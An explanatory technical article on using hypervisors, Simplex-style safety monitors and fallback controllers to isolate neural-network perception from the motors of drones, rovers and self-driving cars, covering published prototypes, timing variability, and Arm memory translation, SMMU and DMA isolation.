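# Isolating Neural-Network Perception with a Hypervisor and a Safety Monitor in Real-Time Autonomous Systems

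## The problem, the parts and where the design came from

Drones, robots and road vehicles increasingly rely on neural networks to perceive their surroundings, and the output of those networks is used to control rotors, wheels or brakes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which its developers fit to example data instead of writing rules by hand. In neural-network perception, the program takes in raw sensor data, usually camera images, and outputs which objects are in the scene and where they are.

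A drone that follows a person can have few steps between the camera image and the motors. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The network receives one picture of the target as a template. For each new frame, it produces candidate rectangles, each with a position, a size and a confidence score, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. A distance-control rule turns that rectangle into flight commands. The drone yaws, rolls or climbs until the rectangle is in the middle of the frame, and moves forward or backward until the rectangle is as large as it was in the template. A lower-level loop, the flight controller, keeps the aircraft stable and carries out the commands.

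If the network draws the rectangle too small, the drone flies towards the person, because under the distance rule a small rectangle means a distant target. If the network is late, the drone steers by where the person was a moment ago. If the rectangles stop coming while the flight controller keeps applying the last command, a drone that was turning keeps turning. An attacker who has broken into the computer that runs the network can send any command, and if the same computer drives the motors, no other part of the drone can block it.

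One design handles these cases by removing the network's direct access to the motors. The network and its supporting software run in one compartment of the chip, the rich domain. A second compartment, the safe domain, holds the connection to the motors, a simpler controller, and a monitor that decides at each step whether the network's or the controller's command reaches the motors. Software called a hypervisor keeps the two compartments apart, but does nothing else. To stop the drone before it reaches the person, the monitor must catch the bad command and the simpler controller must have a safe command to send instead.

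### Three reasons to distrust the perception software

Wrong outputs are the most familiar problem. A network can fail on inputs unlike its training examples, and Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, cite the 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla under automated control hit a tractor-semitrailer. An attacker can also cause a failure with an adversarial pattern, which is an input optimised to produce a chosen error and can be a physical object. Xie and colleagues printed such patterns on umbrellas, which shrink the tracking rectangle and so make the drone fly closer. When they tested their own drone, using networks whose internals they knew, every attempt brought it close enough to capture, crash or attack through its sensors. That success rate depends on knowing the internals, but they also captured or crashed commercial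 drones without that knowledge, in tests covering two DJI models and one from HoverAir, so the threat does not seem confined to the laboratory.

Control software runs its tasks in cycles. A task's period is the time from one start to the next, its deadline is the moment by which its result must be ready, and its worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on the given hardware. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a periodic task by its worst-case execution time C and its period T, with the end of the period as the default deadline. C/T is the share of the processor the task needs, so a monitor that takes at most 1 ms in every 4 ms needs a quarter of a core. If the shares add up to less than a certain threshold and tasks with shorter periods get higher priority, scheduling theory guarantees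 (under a few further conditions) that every task meets its deadline.

That guarantee is only as reliable as the value of C. For a network on a graphics processor (GPU), Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, argue that one can measure the delay but not bound it. They fed the same stored input to the same image network 100,000 times, so any variation had to come from the platform. On an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small GPU computer of the kind robots carry, the slowest inference took up to 4.4 times the median. On an Nvidia L4 data-centre card it took 23.6 times the median. The Jetson ratio varied from 1.1 to 4.4 across power settings and repetitions, which suggests that one test run with little variation is weak evidence that later runs will be as steady. On a programmable chip (FPGA) whose accelerator performs a fixed number of steps, the slowest inference stayed within 1.5 times the median,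 but the chip was slow, needing about 1.3 seconds per frame for the full six-camera network.

Timing also varies in real workloads because some networks do more work on some images than on others, and because vehicles run several networks at once. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) reports that when three networks ran on three separate GPUs and the software merged their results, the merging delay varied far more than the individual networks' running times. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that a program driving the GPU still had occasional long delays when other software ran in the background, even with a processor core reserved for it.

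*Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026), by contrast, found timing jitter well below 1 ms for several detection networks on a Jetson Nano and concluded that they are steady enough for real-time use. The two findings are compatible because a system can have excellent average and 99th-percentile latency even if its slowest frame in 100,000 takes several times longer than the deadline allows, and a braking deadline must be met on that frame too.

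The third reason is the attack surface, meaning all the places where an outsider can feed data or code into a system. Networks run on large frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which use many third-party libraries. The frameworks also need a rich operating system such as Linux, which has a huge body of code because it includes drivers, networking and services for almost any purpose. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, point out that the framework developers did not follow security- or safety-related programming practices. Neither that paper nor the work of Biondi and colleagues quantifies the exposure, so the argument rests on how much code there is and where it comes from. It is still a fairly strong argument, particularly for a machine with an internet connection.

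Safety-critical control usually runs on a real-time operating system such as FreeRTOS or Erika. Such a system is small, and its scheduler is simple enough that engineers can work out in advance whether each task will finish on time. It generally lacks the drivers and libraries that a modern vision network needs, so engineers can rarely move the network onto it. Biondi and colleagues list certification as a separate obstacle, since neither deep-learning frameworks nor Linux meets the coding standards for certified software.

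### Simplex: a complex controller under a simple one

The idea of letting untrusted software control a machine under supervision came from factories and predates modern neural networks. Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute wanted to know how a plant could install a better control program without risking a shutdown. They describe a research department that improved yield and quality on a pilot plant but never got the change into production, because the last person to touch the control code had brought the process down and the line manager didn't want that to happen again.

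The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and use the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a bug in the program, because every copy has it. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, because the old majority outvotes them, while upgrading a majority brings the whole system down if the upgrade contains a bug.

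The Simplex architecture dropped the requirement that controllers produce identical outputs. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within its safety limits. A new controller can then run the plant, with a trusted safety unit between it and the equipment that can take over when needed. In current terms, the architecture has a main controller, which performs well but has no guarantee; a fallback controller, which is simple enough to verify; and a safety monitor, which selects between them.

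In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a motor keeps correcting it, while audience members rewrote the running control program. They could insert any bug they liked at the application level, and according to Sha and colleagues the control never got worse. Resisting an attacker with full administrator rights required a second prototype with three computers, of which the attacker could take over one. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi) extended the argument to commercial components, whose vendors issue new versions whether or not the user wants them.

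Sha summarized the principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity", and Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the result has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. A fast sorting program that nobody can verify runs in one virtual machine, and a slow, verified one runs in another. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. When the fast program finishes, the component checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct and is usually produced quickly.

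A drone's steering commands are harder to check than a list, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the machine, after executing the command, would still be in a state from which the fallback controller can bring it to safety. Those states form the recoverable set. As long as the machine stays inside this set, even a bad command does no lasting harm, and the monitor can let it pass. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the much older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

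The monitor can make two kinds of error. It can miss a hazard by accepting a dangerous situation as safe, or raise a false alarm by switching to the fallback in a safe situation. How the switching rule should be set depends on the machine.

Sha sets three conditions for this approach. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component or the software that links the two (protection). The simple component must run on time (timeliness), and it must do its job correctly despite the faults around it (fault tolerance). A hypervisor can contribute to protection and timeliness, but fault tolerance depends on the quality of the monitor and the fallback controller, which isolation cannot provide.

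### From two computers to one chip

The obvious way to meet the condition of protection is to use two computers. Robotics teams have traditionally used microcontrollers for the motors and a separate Linux computer for perception, according to *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A crash or break-in on one machine cannot overwrite the memory of the other. But every extra computer adds cost, weight, wiring and power draw, and the cable between them can fail. On a battery-powered drone, the added weight and power draw shorten the flight time. Cars are also moving toward fewer computers. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a literature review, covers designs that combine driving functions on one powerful chip, including one with a real-time system for critical tasks and Linux for the heavy computing.

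Engineers call the result a mixed-criticality system, because software whose failure could injure someone shares a platform with software whose failure would only be a nuisance. Sharing a platform without isolation can measurably slow the software. In *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), a network that estimates a drone's position and orientation from camera images ran at 5.5 updates per second when it had a Jetson computer to itself, and at 4.7 when the flight controller ran there too. It is more dangerous when the network delays the flight controller. Real-time extensions to Linux shorten such delays but, as Yen and colleagues note, they do not isolate memory.

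A hypervisor is software that runs several operating systems on one computer and controls which hardware each can use. Each operating system runs in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The designs discussed here use type 1 hypervisors, which run directly on the hardware with no ordinary operating system underneath. Nesti and colleagues prefer this type because its small amount of code leaves less to attack and adds less delay. Many type 1 hypervisors also use static partitioning, which means they divide the cores, memory and devices at start-up and don't change the division afterwards.

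Isolation refers to two separate properties. Spatial isolation means that one domain cannot read or change the other's memory or devices, except through channels the designers have declared. Temporal isolation means that the delay one domain can cause in the other has a known bound. Temporal isolation is harder to achieve, because two domains with separate cores and memory regions may still share caches, buses and memory chips, and delay each other when they use them. This delay is called interference.

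The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. Biondi and colleagues include the hypervisor and the whole safe domain. The chip belongs there too, since a hardware fault can defeat both. The rich domain is outside the trusted base, so it can crash or be taken over by an attacker without invalidating the claim. However, partitioning does not check the contents of the rich domain's messages, and Yen and colleagues warn that a corrupted value can cross a declared channel and reach the motors unless software on the receiving side rejects it.

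### The 2020 proposal and its successors

In 2020, Biondi and colleagues at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa proposed combining the hypervisor with Simplex for neural networks. Their paper reports no experiments, and the design it plans is more ambitious than anything the group has since described building.

The system places several neural controllers in the rich domain, with different designs or training data, and has the safe domain vote on their outputs. The controllers differ because, as Sha and colleagues argued in 1995, identical copies make identical mistakes. Even so, voting helps only to the extent that the networks fail on different inputs. An inference engine in the rich domain schedules the networks to bound their response times, and the monitor uses a timer based on that bound to detect late answers. Two more monitors work at the hypervisor level. One looks for signs of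 intrusion, such as a program jumping to code it should never reach, and the other looks for crashes and failing hardware. Either can force a switch to the fallback controller.

The most unusual part is a look-ahead simulator, which runs a model of the machine with a second copy of the neural controllers to predict whether their commands will lead to trouble. An early warning could matter a good deal, because the fallback controller might be able to continue the task if it takes over early, but may only be able to stop the machine if it takes over late. Biondi and colleagues make the simulator optional because it multiplies the computing load and needs an accurate physical model, which may not exist. The simulator also has to run in the rich domain, next to the networks it copies, so an attacker who controls that domain could presumably disable it. A safety case (the structured argument,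 with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) therefore could not rely on its warnings.

They considered the safety monitor the hardest problem and left it unsolved. Methods from control theory either do not extend to complicated machines or intervene so often that the neural controller is hardly worth having.

In 2023 Cittadini and colleagues, whose work Nesti and colleagues cite, built a working prototype of the two-domain design, a drone that tracks objects by camera. Nesti and colleagues then built a pendulum and a small wheeled rover, and described them in a September 2025 preprint, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, and in its 2026 journal version. The three machines divide their hardware differently, but all keep the motors in the safe domain.

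The networks in the later experiments are tiny. The pendulum's network has 769 parameters, and the rover's network steers using three distance readings from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor. The rover uses its camera only to detect a printed code at the end of the corridor. Neither experiment tests the design around a large vision network, the case that motivates it. Three of the seven authors also declare ties to Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor they used. The paper discusses its limitations carefully, but replication by an unconnected group would be worth having.

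### From sensor to motor

In the two-domain version of the tracking drone, the camera delivers a frame to the rich domain, because the camera's drivers exist for Linux. The network finds the person, and the tracking software works out where the drone should go next. The rich domain writes this request to memory that the hypervisor lets both domains access. The safe domain reads that memory on its own schedule and never waits for Linux. Its monitor checks that the request is recent and compares it with readings from simpler sensors that only the safe domain can access, such as a range finder. If the request passes, it goes to the flight controller. Otherwise, the fallback controller supplies a command, perhaps to hover. The flight controller computes the rotor speeds and sends them to the motors, which the rich domain cannot access.

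The rover's data path has an extra step because its LiDAR feeds the safe domain, which reduces the measurements to three distances and sends them to the network in the rich domain. The network returns a speed and a turning rate. The whole process runs within a 100 ms cycle.

An attacker who takes over Linux on such a drone can get as far as the shared memory and write false requests there. If the network stalls, the check for recent data detects it. The umbrella is harder to handle because the request it causes arrives on time, is well formed and comes from software that nobody has tampered with. The drone therefore keeps its distance only if something in the safe domain measures that distance independently.

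## Deciding what runs in each domain

Before they configure any hypervisor, designers have to decide which functions and which sensors belong in each domain. The decision takes four steps.

1. List every function of the machine, from reading each sensor to driving each motor. Include logging, remote access and the settings that users can change.
2. Mark the functions that could cause physical harm if they fail, run late or fall under an attacker's control.
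3. Put the actuators, the safety monitor and the fallback controller in the safe domain.
4. Trace every input of the monitor and the fallback back to the sensor it comes from. If any processing on the way runs in the rich domain, move that processing, add another sensor, or choose a fallback that can do without the input.

Some functions that can cause harm, such as the network that locates the person, have to stay in the rich domain. For each one, the designers need to know how the monitor will detect a failure and what the fallback will do in response.

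On the drone, the motors, the monitor and a hovering controller go in the safe domain. The hovering controller needs the aircraft's tilt, which the safe domain can get from an inertial unit, a small sensor that measures rotation and acceleration. The monitor needs the distance to the person, which a range finder supplies. A fallback that holds the drone at a fixed point also needs a position, and an inertial unit cannot provide one for long because its errors accumulate. If the only position estimate comes from the camera software on Linux, the designers must either add a sensor or accept a fallback that keeps the drone level but lets it drift with the wind.

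Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues, in *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving*, used a shorter set of criteria to divide Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. A component belongs in the safe domain if it is highly safety-critical, is suitable for certification, and needs no drivers or libraries that a real-time operating system lacks. They assign vehicle control, the connection to the car's internal network (the CAN bus) and the supervising modules to the safe domain. Perception, localization, prediction and planning stay on Linux. These criteria are sensible, but they don't consider where a component's inputs come from, so a controller can meet all of them and still depend on Linux for the car's position.

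Settings are also inputs. Yen and colleagues rate the parts of an industrial robot by how much harm they can do and how often people adjust them, and motor gains and force limits score high on both. If a monitor takes its speed limit from a file that Linux can write, an attacker on Linux can disable the monitor by raising the limit. In Yen and colleagues' design, Linux can only submit a new value, which the real-time domain checks, keeping the last good value if the check fails.

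### When the driver exists only for Linux

The availability of drivers limits these choices. A driver is the program an operating system needs to use a device, and drivers for cameras, fast network interfaces and accelerators often exist only for Linux. Biondi and colleagues therefore give most such devices to the rich domain alone in their 2020 proposal. Both domains can read simpler sensors, which typically connect through basic electronics such as an analogue-to-digital converter.

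As a result, the monitor often cannot use the best sensor on the machine. It may have to check the network's output against a range finder that measures distance well but cannot distinguish a person from a lamp post.

Designers can work around a missing driver in several ways. The pendulum's builders configured the chip's programmable logic to sample the two angle sensors 16,000 times a second, so the real-time software does little more than read the results. This keeps the software small, but someone has to design the circuit. Designers can also share a device through a third virtual machine. In *SPHERE*, a framework for machines with several chips, Biondi, Casini and colleagues (2021) describe a virtual machine that controls the shared devices and handles requests from the others. If the monitor gets its sensor data this way, the third virtual machine becomes part of the trusted base. Another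 option is to send sensor data through Linux if the sensor signs it, though Linux could still withhold it. Designers can also run Linux in the safe domain as well, as the rover's builders did.

Connectors can be as scarce as drivers. The rover's LiDAR needs an Ethernet port and its motors need a USB port, but the rich domain also needs Ethernet for internet access and USB for the camera. The board had enough ports to give each domain one of each. Even so, Nesti and colleagues report that assigning the devices took several rounds and that dividing them complicated testing and debugging.

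### Three prototypes compared

All three of the Pisa group's prototypes use AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chips, which combine four main processor cores with programmable logic (FPGA). The prototypes differ more in software layout than in hardware.

| | Pendulum | Tracking drone | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | ZCU102 | ZCU104 | Kria KR260 |
| Rich domain | Linux on three cores, 2 GB of memory | Linux on three cores | Ubuntu Linux with ROS2 on the remaining cores |
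| Safe domain | Erika on one core, 256 MB of memory | FreeRTOS on one core | Reduced Ubuntu Linux with ROS2 on two cores |
| Sensors in the rich domain | None | Camera | Camera |
| Sensors in the safe domain | Two angle encoders | Inertial unit, two range finders | LiDAR |
| Neural network runs on | Processor cores | FPGA accelerator | Processor cores |
| Actuators in the safe domain | Arm motor | Four rotors | Wheel motors |
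| Monitor's period | 2 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms |

The pendulum has the clearest division of work between domains. Its safe domain reads both sensors, calculates the angles and speeds, and sends them to the network on Linux, so the fallback still has every input it needs if Linux crashes. The drone's Linux domain controls the camera and the accelerator, but the aircraft can stay level and detect obstacles without either.

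The rover's inputs pass the same test, because its monitor and fallback use only LiDAR data. If the camera software fails, the rover will miss the printed code at the end of the course and drive on, but the monitor and fallback should still stop it before the wall. The software that reads the code can therefore stay on Linux.

The weakness of the rover's layout is the operating system in its safe domain. Nesti and colleagues chose Ubuntu because it has the drivers and runs ROS2, a widely used collection of robot software that passes messages between programs. ROS2 gave them ready-made programs for reading the LiDAR and driving the motors. They removed internet access and unneeded services, but the trusted base still includes a Linux kernel, ROS2 and precompiled programs from the device vendors. A bug in any of these could stop the monitor and the fallback at the same moment. The group's 2020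 proposal had assumed a certified safe domain.

The rover's timing is also less predictable. The pendulum's tasks run on Erika and can be checked with scheduling analysis, but the evidence for the rover is 3,000 measured cycles that stayed within the 100 ms limit. This is reassuring for a slow vehicle but doesn't establish an upper bound on cycle time. Nesti and colleagues also report occasional unexpected behaviour from ROS2, which they attribute to its intricate code. The rover's safe domain needed two cores, compared with one for the pendulum.

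The hypervisor still restricts an intruder in the rich domain, who can reach the other copy of Linux only through the shared buffers. But both domains run the same Ubuntu release, so they probably share many flaws. The safe copy is protected mainly by how little data an attacker can send it.

A third domain could limit the damage. Yen and colleagues divide a robot's software into a Linux domain, a real-time control domain and a small safety partition, which alone controls the motor-enable lines, the brakes and the emergency stop. This partition monitors regular signals from the controller and checks commands against fixed limits. If the signals stop, it can cut power to the motors whatever the controller is doing. On the rover, such a partition could stop the wheels when the safe domain's Ubuntu hangs. It could not detect obstacles without the LiDAR, so avoiding a collision would still depend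 on Ubuntu. They measured the timing benefits of partitioning but left systematic fault injection to future work, so the case for the third domain is currently based on its design.

### Moving Apollo's controller off Linux

The alternative to running Linux in the safe domain is to rewrite software that was written for Linux. Belluardo and colleagues ported Apollo's control component to Erika, which car suppliers already use. The component runs every 10 ms and turns the planned path, the estimated position and the vehicle's state into steering, throttle and brake commands. Porting it was much harder than they had expected for a component that looked simple.

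Most of the difficulty came from four libraries. They dropped the logging library to save memory and adapted the other three to Erika's compiler. The library that encodes Apollo's messages also relied on Linux-style threads, which Erika does not have, so they had to remove that dependency by hand. The controller reads its configuration from files, but Erika's standard configuration has no file system. They added a small one, built a 1 MB disk image containing the configuration files, and compiled the image into the program. Erika then failed to start because the compiled controller, which took up about 6 MB, overwrote memory that the system needed while booting, so they had to change Erika's memory layout too.

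On the Linux side, a bridge took the controller's place in Apollo. It copies each message to shared memory as soon as it arrives. If the bridge had run every 10 ms like the original controller, a message could have just missed Erika's read of the memory and waited up to another full period.

The team connected Apollo to a driving simulator and ran the original and divided versions for 15 minutes each. They measured the delay from the arrival of a planning, localization or vehicle-status message to the resulting command. The distributions of delays were very similar in the two versions for all three message types, so the extra domain added little delay. They published histograms without worst-case bounds, and the axis for planning messages runs to 400 ms, so the test does not establish that either version responds quickly enough.

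The prototype also provides little evidence about isolation, because it uses KVM, a type 2 hypervisor, with Apollo's Linux as the host and Erika as a guest. The review *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* points out that such a hypervisor can fail when its host crashes. An attacker who controls the host can presumably also control the guest. Belluardo and colleagues chose KVM because it was convenient for a demonstrator, and they were working on a version for an embedded chip.

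A more recent project has moved a similar controller from Autoware, another open-source self-driving system, to a real-time processor that its developers call a safety island. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Overview*, the developers replaced the ROS2 runtime with small equivalents of its functions built on the Zephyr real-time operating system. This makes the software considerably smaller, but the smaller processor is slower. Calculating the steering takes so long that the default control period is 150 ms, compared with 30 ms on the main computer, according to the Autoware Foundation's *Architecture*. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 3 metres between commands instead of 0.6 metres.

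### A fallback that depends on Linux for its position

Neither port provides an independent fallback, because both controllers still take the planned path and estimated position from Linux. In the Autoware layout, the program that carries messages in both directions also runs on the main computer, and the finished commands return through that program. If the main computer crashes, the controller loses its inputs and its route to the vehicle. Belluardo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave a fallback based on simple sensors such as radar to future work.

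The dependency is easier to overlook when some of the processing runs in the safe domain. The self-driving car in *SPHERE* splits localization between the two domains. On Linux, a program compares LiDAR scans with a stored map and writes the resulting position to shared memory. On the real-time side, a Kalman filter smooths this position by combining a prediction of the car's movement with new measurements. Because the filter runs in the safe domain, someone looking at a diagram of the system may assume that the position is trustworthy.

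A simplified calculation shows why it isn't. Suppose the filter predicts the car's movement perfectly and then shifts its estimate a fixed fraction K of the way towards each new measurement. If Linux reports a position that is always wrong by b metres, the error e changes at each update as follows:

e(new) = (1 − K) × e(old) + K × b

The error therefore approaches b. With K = 0.2 and no initial error, it reaches 89% of the false offset after ten updates. The filter removes random noise but follows a consistent error, which an attacker can easily produce.

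For normal driving, the split is reasonable, since matching scans to a map takes too much computation for the real-time side. Letting a fallback steer by the filtered position would be a mistake. Biondi and colleagues list fault tolerance among the topics for future work on *SPHERE*, so they do not claim that their arrangement would support a fallback.

*Awkernel* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which Autoware's minimum-risk manoeuvre runs on a real-time operating system. This manoeuvre brings the car to a safe stop when no human can intervene. It has its own localizer, which uses only an inertial unit and the vehicle's speed. In a test that replayed recorded simulator data, the sideways position stayed within 0.29 metres of Autoware's own result. The test was meant to show that the software could be moved, and it is not evidence of how a real car would stop.

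A position estimate based only on speed and rotation drifts over time, but an emergency stop is short. A car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² stops in 4 seconds and 40 metres, so a 1% error in measured speed puts the estimate off by about 0.4 metres. The fallback also needs a path to follow, unless it brakes in a straight line, which may take the car out of its lane on a bend. If the fallback uses the last path from Linux, the safe domain has to check that path first.

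Designers should check whether a fallback depends on the rich domain for its clock, its start-up or the signal that triggers it, as well as for data. For example, Jailhouse, the hypervisor that Yen and colleagues use, starts only after Linux has booted, so the partitions depend on Linux behaving correctly until then.

### One chip or two

A second chip does not remove such dependencies by itself. In *QFabric*, Bhattacharya and Chakraborty (2026) tested an Arduino UNO Q, a board that pairs a Linux processor with a separate microcontroller running Zephyr. They ran the same five small tasks on both, then loaded Linux with competing high-priority work. The 99th-percentile delay reached 400 ms for calls to the microcontroller but only 17 ms for calls that stayed on Linux.

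The microcontroller did worse because every call to it started in one Linux program and passed through another. Even on an idle system, this route took about 19 ms. The figures come from a single board with its standard software, but the cause would affect any two-chip design in which Linux has to start the safety task. Bhattacharya and Chakraborty suggest letting the microcontroller's own timer start the work. A fallback with its own timer, sensors and motor connection would avoid the problem.

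With those connections in place, a second chip protects against failures that a hypervisor cannot contain. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) argued that even a formally verified fallback can fail because of errors in the operating system, the supporting software or the processor it runs on. Two virtual machines can each have their own operating system and supporting software, but they share the processor. If the safety claim has to hold when that processor overheats, loses power or has a design fault, the fallback needs its own chip and power supply.

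Cars can carry the extra hardware more easily than small drones. The Autoware Foundation's *Latest News* (2025) presents a blueprint in which a physically separate safety island handles supervision, fallback control and emergency actuation. Arm has documented a two-board demonstration that runs Autoware on one computer and the control software on an NXP real-time processor. The car in *SPHERE* uses a hypervisor and two chips. One chip handles the demanding object detection, while the other runs Linux and a real-time system side by side.

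Besides saving weight and power, a single chip lets its domains exchange data quickly. On the rover, more than 99% of small messages made the round trip between domains in 10 microseconds or less, whereas an empty message on the idle UNO Q typically took 7.7 ms. Some chips also have additional cores designed for real-time work. The pendulum's chip has two, and running the fallback on one of them would free a main core, though the fallback would still share the chip's power supply and main memory.

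The second chip's requirements depend on whether the machine can simply stop. For the rover, a cheap microcontroller that cuts motor power when the main board stops sending signals would handle many failures. A drone falls if its power is cut, so its second chip would need an inertial unit, control of the rotors and enough software to fly the drone.

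## Separating memory and devices

Putting the monitor and the motors in the safe domain helps only if Linux cannot write to that domain's memory or operate its devices. The chip's hardware enforces most of this separation, using tables that the hypervisor fills in at start-up.

### How the processor refuses a write

The Pisa group's prototypes all run on Arm processors. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) describes the privilege levels of these processors. Ordinary programs run at level EL0, operating-system kernels at EL1, the hypervisor at EL2 and the chip's secure firmware at EL3. Software cannot change the settings of a level above its own. An attacker who takes over a Linux program and then the Linux kernel has moved from EL0 to EL1, but still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the firmware to reach a higher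 level.

Every memory access from a virtual machine goes through two translations. Linux's page table converts the program's virtual address into a guest address, which Linux treats as a location in real memory. The hypervisor's table then converts the guest address into the actual physical address. The hypervisor keeps its table in memory that Linux cannot reach, and only software at EL2 or above can make the processor use a different one.

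Here is a small made-up memory map, with addresses in hexadecimal:

| Physical addresses | Contents | Guest addresses in the hypervisor's table for Linux |
|---|---|---|
| 0x40000000–0x7FFFFFFF | Linux, 1 GB | 0x00000000–0x3FFFFFFF |
| 0x80000000–0x8FFFFFFF | Safe domain, 256 MB | No entry |
| 0x90000000–0x90000FFF | Shared buffer, 4 KB | 0x50000000–0x50000FFF |
| 0xA0000000–0xA0000FFF | Motor controller | No entry |

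Suppose a Linux program writes to its virtual address 0x00402010.

1. The processor looks up this address in Linux's page table and gets guest address 0x12345010.
2. It looks up the guest address in the hypervisor's table, which adds 0x40000000 to addresses in this range, and gets physical address 0x52345010.
3. That address is in Linux's own memory and the table permits writing, so the write goes ahead.

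An attacker who controls the Linux kernel might try to overwrite the monitor's speed limit, which is in the safe domain's private memory at physical address 0x80001000. The attacker can change Linux's page table to produce any guest address, but the hypervisor's table maps none of them to that memory. The table has no entry for guest address 0x80001000, so the processor blocks the write and transfers control to the hypervisor, which is called a trap. Guest address 0x40001000 would map to the speed limit if the table applied the same offset there, but Linux's range ends just below that address, so this write fails too.

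The hypervisor must then handle the virtual machine that attempted the forbidden access. *The Omnivisor*, by Ottaviano, Ciraolo and colleagues, tested such an access on the Jailhouse hypervisor. Jailhouse shut down the virtual machine that made the access, and its target kept running at normal speed. If the neural network's virtual machine did this on a drone, the drone would lose the network and fly on the fallback.

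The extra translation slows software only slightly. Martins and Pinto measured a slowdown of less than 1% with Jailhouse, Xen and Bao on a set of automotive and industrial benchmarks under Linux. With seL4 the slowdown reached 7%, mainly because the version tested could only map memory in small pages, so the processor had to look up translations more often. RISC-V processors offer an equivalent mechanism, which *Violet* (2026) uses to keep a Linux guest inside its own memory and device addresses. *Violet* notes that the tables control which addresses a guest can use, but not how much it slows other guests through shared caches and memory.

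### Devices that write to memory themselves

The processor applies these tables only to its own accesses. Cameras, network interfaces and neural accelerators often copy data to memory without involving the processor, a technique called direct memory access (DMA). An attacker in the Linux kernel could program the camera interface to store its next frame at 0x80001000. The transfer would bypass the processor's tables, and the image would overwrite the speed limit. A driver bug that produces a wrong address could have the same effect.

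An I/O memory management unit, called a system memory management unit (SMMU) on Arm chips, closes this gap. It sits between the devices and memory. Each transfer carries an identifier showing which device started it. The unit uses that device's table to translate the address, and blocks the transfer if the address has no entry. According to Ottaviano and colleagues, a partitioning hypervisor typically gives a device the same memory regions as the virtual machine that owns it. The camera interface could then write to Linux's memory but not to the monitor's.

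Designers have to check that the unit covers every device, because some parts of a chip can reach memory without passing through such a unit. They also need to check the device identifiers, because the unit cannot give different tables to two devices with the same identifier. An accelerator in programmable logic needs particular care, because whoever designs the circuit also decides which addresses it sends.

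### The other processors on the chip

The same gap exists for processor cores outside the main cluster, such as the two real-time cores on the Zynq UltraScale+ and any that developers build in its programmable logic. The real-time cores have no address translation, only a simpler memory protection unit that holds a table of permitted regions. Software running on the core can generally reprogram this unit, so it helps against bugs but not against an attacker who controls the core.

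Most partitioning hypervisors ignore real-time cores and cores in the programmable logic, or treat them as devices belonging to a virtual machine on the main cores. Linux can then load any program onto a real-time core, and that program may be able to reach memory that Linux itself cannot. Omnivisor, an extension of Jailhouse, runs isolated virtual machines on these cores. Before it starts one, it programs protection units at the entrances to memory and to the devices, so that the core can reach only what the virtual machine's configuration file lists. It also blocks the core from the control registers of other virtual machines' DMA engines, which the core could otherwise use to make forbidden transfers. Accesses from cores in the programmable logic go through the SMMU.

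Ottaviano and colleagues tested the extension with a small periodic task, which ran first on a real-time core and then on a RISC-V core in the programmable logic. Two seconds into each run, another part of the chip began to access the task's memory. They compared Omnivisor with a version of Jailhouse that had just enough added code to start programs on these cores.

| Source of the accesses | Jailhouse | Omnivisor |
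|---|---|---|
| Main cores | No failure | No failure |
| Other real-time core | Crash | No failure |
| Traffic generators in the programmable logic | Crash | No failure |

Jailhouse blocked accesses from the main cores because they pass through its translation tables. The crashes came from the parts of the chip that Jailhouse did not control. This is fairly convincing evidence that a hypervisor can isolate the main cores properly and still leave the safe domain exposed, although the test used one board and simple, repeated accesses rather than a determined attack.

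Even with forbidden accesses blocked, the task took up to 142% longer on the real-time core and 85% longer on the RISC-V core when all the other components used memory heavily. Limits of about 5 MB/s on the other components' memory traffic cut these delays to 7% and 6%. An uncompressed full-HD colour frame is about 6 MB, so a camera under the same limit would deliver less than one frame per second. The experiment shows that the controls work, but a machine with neural-network perception would need much looser limits.

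### Assigning devices and interrupts

Software operates a device by reading and writing its registers, which appear as memory addresses. To give a device to one domain, the hypervisor puts those addresses in that domain's table and leaves them out of the other's. The domain can then access the hardware directly through its ordinary driver, an arrangement called pass-through. In the example map, Linux cannot send a command to the motor controller because its table doesn't include the controller's addresses. However, the tables work in pages of at least 4 KB, so if two devices have registers in the same page, the hypervisor cannot use translation alone to assign them to different domains.

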